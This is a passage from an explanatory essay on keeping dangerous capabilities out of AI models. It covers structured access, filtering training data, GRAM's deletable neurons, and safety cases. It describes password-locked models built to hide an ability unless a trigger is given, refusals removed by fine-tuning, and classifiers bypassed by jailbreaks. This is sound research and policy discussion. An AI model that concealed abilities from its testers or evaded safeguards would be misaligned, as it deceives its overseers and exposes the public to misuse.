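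Testers could also be missing hidden abilities in ordinary models, so researchers have built models with deliberately hidden abilities to check whether testing methods find them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a weak model's answers otherwise. In 80% of the training examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, to teach the model to respond only to the right one. The researchers know the ability is in the weights because the password brings it out, so if testers without the password can't find it, their methods are at fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that, across earlier studies, fine-tuning on a few examples was a particularly efficient way to draw out such abilities. A tester who only asks questions, or who allows the model too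 little reasoning, may wrongly report that the model lacks an ability.

### Two kinds of safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. A company might argue that its system can't do a dangerous thing, or that the people who would misuse the ability can't access it, and these two claims need different evidence.

A claim that a model can't do something has to hold for the weights and everything connected to them. The company could rely on a limit built into the service, such as a schema that permits only two answers. Otherwise it has to show that the model lacks the ability, and still lacks it after capable testers fine-tune the model on relevant data and supply missing information. Several researchers cited by O'Brien and colleagues consider resistance to many kinds of tampering strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. A low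 benchmark score or a long record of refusals is much weaker evidence.

A developer that claims to control access to a capability can concede that the model has it. The claim depends on restrictions that stop people who try to bypass them, weights that nobody can steal, and staff who keep watching for new ways around the restrictions. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it argued for selling Claude Fable 5 to the public.

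In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that developers should keep control of a system and let people use it, ideally through a cloud service, instead of releasing it for anyone to run. The developer then has to limit how people use the system and stop them from escaping the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the software runs on the developer's computers. Shevlane argued that developers could keep dangerous abilities from spreading widely this way and still let people use the safe ones. A developer can also correct a mistake by tightening the limits or withdrawing access, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

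Leaked weights are the most serious problem for this approach. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring. The model's trained refusals would come with the weights, but Maiwald and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove them at negligible cost. Structured access is irrelevant to openly released models for the same reason. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering experiment, EleutherAI argues that suppressing knowledge is plausible only when people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

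People can also trust a gate too much. Rathi and Radford argue that even the classifiers around commercial models have been bypassed by jailbreaks that took little effort to find. As with Fable 5, somebody may find a way past a gate within days of the release, so the company has to keep paying for supervision as long as it sells the model. Removal needs no such supervision, and a jailbreak can't release knowledge that the model never had. Rathi and Radford also expect a filtered model to be easier to monitor, because without ready knowledge it would have to reason about a dangerous task at length in writing, which gives a classifier much more text to judge.

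One objection to removing a capability in training is that it removes useful knowledge along with harmful knowledge. The virology that might help someone make a virus more dangerous also helps researchers develop vaccines. Anthropic can lift Fable 5's biology classifiers for approved researchers, whereas a developer has to train a filtered model further to add the missing knowledge.

A model may also regain an ability that the filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists research in which models worked out general facts from scattered pieces in their training data, and treats the effect on filtering as an open question. Designers also can't filter for an ability they don't expect, such as the Mythos-class models'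 skill with virus shells.

Filtering training data probably works better for removing facts than for removing skills and habits. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can catch most of its sources. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful replies. Finding flaws in software seems closer to a skill. It draws on the same understanding as ordinary programming, and a developer can't filter out everything that teaches programming if it wants to sell the model to programmers. Anthropic accepts in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

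On the forum LessWrong, O'Brien himself worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

### Removing a capability for some customers only

A developer that keeps its weights private can combine removal with controlled access. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the capable model by training the filtered one on the missing material, which they expect to be fairly cheap for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues propose using their filter's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use documents in its prompt. A provider could connect the model to a specialist database for approved researchers only.

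Roland and colleagues have tested a way to get several such models from one training run. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use all its knowledge to make predictions, but what it learns is stored mostly or entirely in the virology neurons. The developer can later delete those neurons for some customers and keep them for others. With four subjects, one run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

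A test of GRAM used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's group of neurons removed the subject nearly as well as filtering it out of the training data, and the removal resisted fine-tuning about as well. After an unlearning method, fine-tuning restored the subject almost completely. When the researchers left half of the training data unlabelled, GRAM did better than filtering, because unlabelled virology material still tended to go into the virology neurons.

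So far, Roland and colleagues have measured only how well their models predict text, not what the models can do with the knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. If it did, a thief who stole the public version would get a model without the sensitive neurons. The company would still have to protect the complete version and decide whom to trust with it.
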